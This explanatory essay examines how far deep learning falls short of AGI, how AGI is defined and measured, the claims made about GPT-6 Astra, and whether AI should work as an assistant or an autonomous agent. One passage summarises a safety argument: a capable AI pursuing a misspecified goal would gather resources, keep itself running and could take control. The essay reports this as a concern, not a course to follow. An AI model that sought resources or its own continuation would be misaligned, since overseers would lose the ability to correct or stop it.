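# How far deep learning falls short of general intelligence, and whether AI should be built as assistants or autonomous agents

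## What is the dispute about?

Deep learning is a way of making software by training it instead of writing out rules. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They run it on large amounts of data and change the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. The best-known results are large language models (LLMs), the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several of the companies that build LLMs expect the same approach to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across a broad range of mental tasks, but many researchers doubt that it will.

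The second argument is about how AI systems should be used, rather than what they can do. An AI system can work as an assistant, which helps with a task while a person chooses the steps and decides what happens. It can also work as an agent, which takes a goal and then chooses and carries out a sequence of actions. People disagree about how much work should go to agents, and they would still disagree even if they agreed on what the systems can do. Both arguments depend on details of how developers build and run these systems.

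### How developers build a current system

Pretraining comes first. A program cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The program then looks up which token really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. Over a text of T tokens, with θ for the weights, the average penalty is

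L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The penalty is 0.69 for a token to which the network gave probability 0.5, and 4.6 for a token to which it gave 0.01. The training program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the average penalty, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this with the next batch, through trillions of tokens. Weights that reflect the fact that Paris is in France predict text about Paris better, so training gradually moves towards them without anyone entering the fact. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor helper, because a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes another question.

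Developers then usually train the model on example conversations and move on to reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces several outputs for the same request, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. People can provide the scores. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) described feedback from thousands of human raters as part of modern practice, and its cost as a major bottleneck. Scoring is cheaper for mathematics and programming, because software can compare an answer with the known one or run code against tests. According to a 2026 R&D World report, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that better pretraining makes the later trial and error faster, because the model starts out more capable and makes fewer mistakes.

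Since about 2024, developers have also made models more capable by having them do more computation when answering. A reasoning model writes out its working before its answer, and in that working it can try an approach, check it and drop it. Each token requires another pass through the network, so longer working means more computation on the problem. RL on checkable answers makes the working useful because it raises the probability of whatever steps led to right answers. The weights stay fixed while the model works. AAAI calls this kind of reasoning "plausible", in contrast to the reasoning of formal solvers, whose conclusions follow with certainty from their premises.

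An LLM by itself only outputs text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness gives the model the user's goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. If the model's output contains a request, such as to run code or open a web page, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. Nicola Jones describes a simple case in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. In the Program-Aided Language project, an LLM converts a plain-language problem into Python code, the computer runs the code, and an LLM puts the result back into plain language.

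This arrangement matters for the argument over agents because the same weights can be used in a chat window with no tools, or in a harness that lets the model run for hours with access to a company's email. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends in large part on the harness and permissions people choose for it, although developers also train models specifically for long tasks.

### Weights and context

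A model's answer can draw on information in its weights and in its context. The weights hold what the model retained from training, but no one can read a fact from them as they would from a database. AAAI calls this "reconstructive memory", meaning that an LLM rebuilds a fact from scattered bits of information each time instead of fetching it from a fixed store. The context is the current input, which includes the user's messages, any documents, tool results and the model's own working so far.

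Suppose an accountant tells a model that her firm's financial year starts in April. The model's answers will probably reflect this for the rest of the conversation, because her sentence is part of the input on every turn. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. If she opens a new conversation the next day, the April rule has no effect unless the software around the model saved a note and puts it back into the input. Someone would have to train the model further to get the rule into the weights.

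Developers work around this with retrieval, in which the harness searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the context. The results depend on the quality of the collection. AAAI points out that a system that draws on the whole web can include satirical stories in its answers.

People who argue about whether these systems "learn" often mean different things by the word. A defender may be thinking of how well a model picks up a new format from three examples in its context, while a critic is thinking of the model's weights, which stay the same after a day's work. Some insiders share the critic's concern. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said around the company's I/O conference in 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*,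 he added that they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

### What AI can do, and what it should do alone

Ability is a fact about a system, even if people struggle to measure it. The people who build and deploy the system mostly choose its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person's direction or approval. Plenty of people either rate AI highly and oppose agents or rate it poorly and favour them.

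The objection from weakness is that an agent takes many steps with nobody checking them, so even a small error rate can make it fail. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and none is caught, a task of a hundred steps succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same error rate is much less of a worry in an assistant, because a person looks at each step. The reasoning chapter of the AAAI report calls for more research on guaranteeing that LLMs reason correctly, and says that such guarantees matter particularly for autonomous agents.

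The chapter on ethics and safety in the same report sets out an objection based on how capable AI could become. People find it hard to specify an objective correctly, which the chapter calls the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. A very capable system achieves a slightly wrong objective that a weak system would mostly fail at, and almost any objective gives the capable system a reason to gather resources and keep itself running. The chapter quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

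So two people can both oppose autonomous agents while holding opposite views of the technology. A large gain in reliability ought to reassure someone who thinks agents are too clumsy and alarm someone who thinks they could become too powerful to stop.

Both worries turn up among working researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked more than 4,000 of them, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Poor performance, such as confident false answers, and the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values and under control each accounted for 4.0% of the replies. Deliberate misuse by people accounted for 10.6%. One respondent in that group dismissed rogue superintelligence and worried instead about "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit".

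Support for agents also comes from both optimists and skeptics about LLMs. Brockman, who told an interviewer that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, described an engineer at OpenAI who now gives the model a design document and gets back a working, tested piece of systems software. *Position* (2026) is less optimistic about the models. It accepts that scaling works but argues that each further increase brings less improvement, and it recommends agentic systems as the way past that bottleneck.

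Francesca Rossi, the IBM researcher who chaired the AAAI panel, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that AI has to "truly understand, not just predict" to get near AGI, and separately that it should augment human intelligence and not replace it. These views are independent, so she could change her mind about LLMs and still want people to stay in charge of the work.

### The camps on ability

People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction. Most positions fall into three rough camps.

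One camp, which includes Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects more training and more computing power to be enough to reach general intelligence. In early 2025 Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, as Fortune (2025) reported. Fortune also observed that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy. The camp's favourite text is "The bitter lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that since the 1950s researchers have repeatedly tried to build human insight into machines, and that methods relying on data, search and computation have repeatedly worked better.

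Another camp wants to keep deep learning but supplement it, usually with symbolic AI, an older approach based on explicit rules and logic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is its best-known advocate, and Rossi's employer IBM backs it. Jones reports in Scientific American that Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built a hybrid system to answer questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. In it, a neural network recognises the objects and a symbolic program works out their relations. Mao says a purely neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on the task, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth. That is a large saving, but the rules of this task are easy to write down, and human common sense has proved much harder to encode. The Cyc project began trying to do so by hand in 1984 and now holds more than 25 million axioms.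 The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls its attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

The third camp would replace LLMs, though not necessarily neural networks. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now at AMI Labs, says that scaling up LLMs will not produce human-level AI, and he is working on alternatives. He has called the neurosymbolic approach "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Sutton is hard to place in any one camp. According to R&D World, he has publicly praised Marcus for his long campaign on the limitations of LLMs, but he told Nature in 2025 that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake".

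Critics of scaling also make two separate claims. Marcus argues that the gains from scaling are fading. He says that scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's performance and the data and computing power used to train it, are observations that could stop holding, and he cites Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as disappointments. Both models date from 2025, so this claim needs rechecking with every new release. LeCun argues that the gains are of the wrong kind, so more of them would not answer his objection.

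The harness makes the first two camps harder to tell apart. Jones counts an LLM that writes Python and has a computer run it as a neurosymbolic system, because Python is a symbolic language. Companies that believe in scaling also sell such systems as standard products. Both camps can cite these systems as evidence, which makes the phrase "current approaches" ambiguous in a survey.

### What researchers told the surveys

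Alongside the work of a 24-researcher panel, which published its report in March 2025, AAAI polled its wider community. It received 475 responses, 67% from academia and 19% from corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students. As O'Donovan and colleagues restate the result, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. 77% prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI, but that question was about research goals and doesn't show what respondents thought of agents.

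Many writers have cited the 76% figure, and some have changed what it refers to. Fortune presented it as support for LeCun's view of LLMs. Jones wrote that the members had rejected the idea that neural networks alone would be enough, and Brodsky wrote much the same about deep learning. The survey's wording covers all current approaches, as each respondent understood them. Jones's version is closer to a different question in the same survey, where 61.8% of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

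Respondents could also skip topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people. It also reflects opinion at a time when reasoning models were only just arriving. The panel's report treats research on "so-called 'large reasoning models'" as one of several efforts to make LLM reasoning more dependable.

A later survey asked a similar question of far fewer people. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Of these, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are enough, and 26.2% said that they might be. Opinion may well have changed between the two surveys, but the drop from 76% to 52% doesn't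 measure by how much, because Cybernews used different wording, offered a "might" option and drew on a different population. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

In the same poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, while only 19.4% said that current methods are enough to reach it. At least a few respondents must therefore believe that AGI exists without having said that current methods are enough. Cybernews had given them all the same definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

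## What would count as human-level general intelligence?

The field has never agreed on a definition of AGI, although Cybernews used a single one for its poll. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, grouped the best-known definitions by what each counts as an achievement, then used them to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under definitions based solely on task performance. It failed under those based on learning efficiency, a profile of human abilities or Google DeepMind's scale of levels, and there was too little evidence to judge it on economic usefulness. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute, but it is still clear from the main definitions why they disagree.

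### Breadth and level of performance

In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates a system on performance and generality. Performance is how the system compares with people on a given task. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

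*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out levels of AI performance measured against skilled adults. A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as Virtuoso but narrow. The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. According to Aguilera Briones, the Competent level matches what most people previously meant by AGI.

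The scale lets people say how far along a system is, while other definitions only give a yes or a no. But it relies on the phrase "most tasks", and there is no agreed list of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scale treats a system as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality instead. The scale also ignores how a system acquires its abilities, so an ability that took a trillion words of training counts the same as one that took an afternoon.

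DeepMind has since tried to turn the idea into a test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They propose giving private tasks for each faculty to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, then reporting what share of the people each system beats. So far they have profiled only hypothetical systems. They say that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the good tests are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

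The comparison group changed between the two DeepMind papers, so an AI system could easily be above the median for one group and below it for the other. For example, the median adult with a high-school education can't translate a contract from Finnish, but the median adult skilled at that task is a working translator.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, after accounting for its built-in knowledge, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. He thinks it is a mistake to measure skill instead, because a developer can get a system to reach almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and the system may still be useless at anything else.

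Priors are what the system has before it starts on a task, experience is what it sees while learning it, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test cases differ from the practice cases. Stripped of its weightings, his formula is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, although watching them play afterwards wouldn't reveal the difference.

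This definition rules out memorisation, which the DeepMind levels do not. But nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because Chollet measures priors and experience as quantities of information that no general method can compute, so researchers use benchmarks instead. The definition also gives no credit for knowledge. A quick learner that knew nothing would score well but be of little use until it had learned something.

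### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it takes its test from psychology. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who rarely take the same side in an argument.

Hendrycks and colleagues started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. One version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the group left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and movement, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score. Within each, they adapted the kinds of questions psychologists ask people and gave points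 for the narrower skills a model had.

| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
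| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Much of the 30-point gain came from mathematics and reasoning, and from hearing and sight, where GPT-4 had scored zero. The three reasoning points GPT-5 lost were for inferring rules from examples, where it scored two of four, and for adapting to unstated rules from feedback alone, where it scored zero of one. Both models scored zero of four for avoiding hallucinations (confident false answers) and zero for storing new long-term memories. The memory tests include recalling last week's film or a grocery list, and neither model retained anything between sessions.

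Hendrycks and colleagues say that the total score can mislead and that other weightings would be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also explain that a score of 100% means mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or on keeping a musical beat. Burnell and colleagues count this test among those that lack a solid comparison with human performance.

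The two groups disagree more sharply about tools. Suppose the harness saves the accountant's April rule and puts it back into her next conversation. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like saying a person gets more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues call comparable workarounds "capability contortions", in which a model's strengths hide a missing ability. One example is filling the context with huge documents to make up for a lack of lasting memory, which they say stops working once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. A product could therefore have a useful memory by Burnell and colleagues' method and still get few or no points for it from Hendrycks and colleagues.

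### What a zero does to the total

Adding up points lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong, since general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere and a system is limited by its weakest part. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalised means. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, the mean with exponent p is

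M_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10 ]^(1/p)

When p = 1, M_p is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and when p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more a weak score lowers the result. Fourati averages M_p over every value of p from −1 to 1 and calls the result a coherence score. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

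As percentages, GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, where the zero is for memory storage. The other nine scores have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%. Including the zero lowers the arithmetic mean to 57%, but it lowers the geometric mean to zero. The geometric mean is calculated by multiplying the scores together, so a single zero makes it zero however high the other scores are.

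Fourati keeps the overall score from falling to zero by replacing each zero with one millionth of the full score. This table shows how GPT-5's overall score changes when only the memory storage score varies and the other published scores stay the same.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 57% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
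| 0.0001% (the floor) | 57% | 15% | 0% | 23% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 37% | 48% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% | 54% |

The second row is slightly below Fourati's own results of 16% and 24% because he used 58% as GPT-5's total instead of the published 57%. The 15% in that row means very little, since a small enough floor would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The coherence score hardly depends on the floor.

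The coherence score does depend on whether a model scores zero anywhere. Fourati himself tried raising memory storage to 30% and reported a large rise in the score. The third row is more awkward for him. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so the smallest improvement they could record in memory is one point out of ten, and that would raise GPT-5's coherence score from 23% to 48%. A model could make that jump in one release with a mediocre memory feature, and it would be reported as AI going from a quarter of the way to AGI to half.

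In support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, much closer to 24% than to 58%. But percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, so the match may be a coincidence. He also applies the method within each domain. GPT-5's auditory score then drops from 60% to almost nothing, because the model got full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or the sounds within words. By this reasoning, a blind adult would score zero for vision and therefore have a geometric mean of zero overall, even though blind people clearly have general intelligence.

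Whether 57% or 24% is the better summary depends on the job. Someone who wants a proof checked this afternoon doesn't need the model to remember it tomorrow, but a company that wants an employee would find the same gap severely limiting. Hendrycks and colleagues make the latter point with a hypothetical system that scores 90% overall but has no memory storage.

Both totals are for models that are now old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati applied his method to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, so those results can't extend the series.

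### Economic usefulness

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

The definition concerns something that governments and workers care about, and the evidence for it would be hard to fake, since employers would hand over the work and stop hiring people to do it. It is also the only one of the four that requires autonomy. A system that could do every job in an office would arguably still fail if the people in charge chose to use it as an assistant and approve each step.

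Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and it leaves out much of what people value in care or ethical judgement. The standard also changes over time, because work tends to fall in price once machines can do it cheaply, and it then makes up a smaller share of the economic work at which the next system has to outperform people.

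Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a test that a very good narrow product might pass. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

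### Is human intelligence general?

All four definitions use people as the measure, and Yann LeCun thinks this makes the word "general" misleading. He said in a December 2025 interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, evolution specialised people for getting around in the physical world and dealing with one another, and they are poor at many other things, including chess. He thinks they seem general to themselves because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to think about.

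Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so it can in principle learn anything computable. He cited the invention of chess as an example of this generality.

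LeCun replied that the disagreement was partly about vocabulary, and he supported his position with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, a yes-or-no judgement about what the eye sees is a function from a million bits to one bit, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. He estimated that describing all the connections in a brain would take about 3 × 10^15 bits, so brains can implement at most 2^(3 × 10^15) of these functions, a vanishingly small share.

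The count is correct, but nearly all of those functions are patternless, and no machine that anyone could build would do much better. The count refutes a claim to universality that Hassabis hadn't made. His own argument is also weak, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited storage is a Turing machine too, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The exchange does show that somebody has to choose which tasks count, and that choosing human ones is a convention.

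Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, had set a much lower bar. In an October 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, they argued that the leading language models were already AGI. These models could discuss almost any topic in many languages and follow instructions for tasks they had not been specifically trained to do. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 electronic computer that was slow and unreliable but still general-purpose.

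GPT-4 was one of the best models available when the 2023 claim was made, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave it a score of 27%, with zeros for four abilities. The two verdicts are compatible if the claim is about the kind of intelligence GPT-4 has and the score measures its level. Morris's team used words similar to the claim's when it labeled the chatbots of the time "Emerging AGI". People who reject the claim are mostly saying that this lowest level shouldn't count as AGI.

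### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model designed to work directly in other software. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. According to Information Age, he expected that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and he added, "I think it might be about this model." Earlier in the year he had still put AGI in the future, telling Big Technology in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that the question of how far text models can go was answered and that "it is going to go to AGI".

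Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X three days after the launch. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported his first such announcement of the year, in March. According to R&D World, that claim relied on a definition of AGI as an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. If AGI in that sense already existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra.

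A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is linked to the field's long-running academic conference, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web, in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), disagrees about Brockman, and says that he used another of OpenAI's phrases, "generally smarter than humans". That phrase settles little, and Johnson responded by asking which humans it refers to and what AI would be smarter at.

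Chollet's definition gives the claims their best support. The AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that counting actions measures how much experience of a game a player needed. But Chollet's formula also divides by what the learner started with, and Astra started with the results of OpenAI's largest training run. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

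The DeepMind levels rank a system against skilled adults, but Astra's published scores only give the share of tasks it completed. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, 72.6% of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% of those in AutomationBench. A score of 41% could be above the median professional or well below it, so Astra may be a Competent AGI, but these scores can't establish that.

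The available evidence can't show whether an AI system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. Scores on office and programming benchmarks are some evidence about paid work, but "most economically valuable work" also includes jobs that involve lifting and driving. Axios also cautioned that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do its advanced tasks in real use without critical errors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here, Information Age reports.

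On the Hendrycks profile, the main obstacle to counting Astra as a human-level general intelligence is that several proposed dimensions of intelligence remain untested on it, as the AGI Society notes. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. The AGI Society also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

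The Next Web points out that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang's post also advertised 400,000 more Nvidia chips. Huang could still be right, but his financial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026). Forrester, a consultancy, thinks the critics are cheating too, because Marcus helped to write the Hendrycks definition but answered Huang with ten harder tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus could meet that complaint by scoring Astra on the definition he helped to write, since Hendrycks and colleagues designed the test so that anyone can mark a system by hand.

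## Can deep learning solve problems unlike those it was trained on?

Marcus was disputing claims like Huang's long before GPT-6 Astra. His argument, which he and Chollet have both made for years, is that a neural network fits a curve to its training data, so its answers are reliable only close to that data, while general intelligence has to cope with situations the data doesn't cover. If both premises are true, more data makes the reliable region larger but never produces general intelligence, because some situations will always fall outside that region.

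### Interpolation and composition

Suppose someone trains a small network to square numbers, using a few hundred examples between 0 and 10. Given 4.5, it will output something close to 20.25, because it can interpolate between training examples on both sides. Given 50, it has to extrapolate beyond its examples, and its output will probably be far from 2,500 because nothing in the training determined its outputs in that range. A child who has learned to multiply a number by itself can square both numbers with the same rule.

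In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) argued that networks generalise well only when they have a great deal of data and the test resembles it. He granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but people manage with far less. He made up the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21, and after that one definition you can work out whether your best friend has one. A DeepMind system that played Atari games had supposedly learned that the best way to win Breakout was to dig a tunnel through the wall. But when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the paddle's height or added a wall in the middle of the screen, a newer DeepMind system could no longer play well.

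Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. Anyone who understands the made-up word "schmister" also understands "my schmister's piano teacher", without having met the phrase before. Marcus cited 2017 experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni on recurrent networks, which predate today's LLMs. The networks did well when the test cases differed only slightly from the training cases, but failed badly when they had to recombine what they had learned.

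Chollet applies the argument to LLMs in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He calls an LLM an "interpolative database" of facts and small text-processing programs. A prompt retrieves some of them, and the model can blend them, for example to explain list-sorting in the voice of a pirate. He thinks it can't write a new program for a new kind of problem, and that its stored programs are inexact. By his figures, LLMs that don't run code add numbers correctly only about 70% of the time, because they estimate a sum from similar sums instead of carrying digits. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the trick question that compares one kilo of each appears all over the web.

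This argument is hard to apply to text, where "between" has no obvious meaning. Almost any prompt longer than a few sentences is new. Whether it counts as close to the training data depends on how the network represents text internally, so a critic can always explain a success afterwards as interpolation. The argument becomes testable when someone specifies in advance a change that should make a model that only fits curves fail.

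### School problems with the details changed

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on variations of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. The researchers, mostly at Apple, turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They kept the new numbers in roughly the old range, so the arithmetic was no harder.

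Changing the numbers hurt the models more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the range for the variants, which suggests that some of the originals had got into the training data. For GPT-4o the drop was negligible. The spread between versions is weak evidence of fragile reasoning, though Mirzadeh and colleagues treat it as a sign of it. They point to one small model, Gemma2-9B, whose best and worst results were more than 12 points apart. But a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right has a standard deviation of four points on a 100-question test, so its best and worst scores out of 50 tests could easily be 18 points apart by luck.

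Another version, GSM-NoOp, added an irrelevant clause to the questions. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Giving the models eight worked examples of the same question without the irrelevant clause mostly didn't help, although some of the weaker models did much better with them.

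GSM-NoOp is better evidence for the critics, because the extra clause leaves the mathematics unchanged. Marcus described a similar result in 2018. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had inserted irrelevant sentences into reading-comprehension passages, and the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. A defender could reply that children might subtract the small kiwis too, since teachers rarely mention a number for no reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues assert that a pupil with real mathematical understanding wouldn't be confused by a change of names, but they didn't test any pupils. The models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so their results are for systems that few people would now choose.

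### Puzzles made longer until the models fail

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models had overcome these weaknesses by making four puzzles bigger while keeping their rules fixed. In the best known, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had up to 64,000 tokens and no tools, and had to write out every move for a simulator to check.

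On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As puzzles neared the size at which reasoning models failed, the models wrote out less reasoning, even though they had most of their token allowance left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

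Claude also made more than 100 correct moves in some Hanoi puzzles, yet went wrong after about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. In that puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing examples are scarce on the web. If so, Claude's success depended more on how familiar the puzzle was than on how many moves it took, as the interpolation argument predicts.

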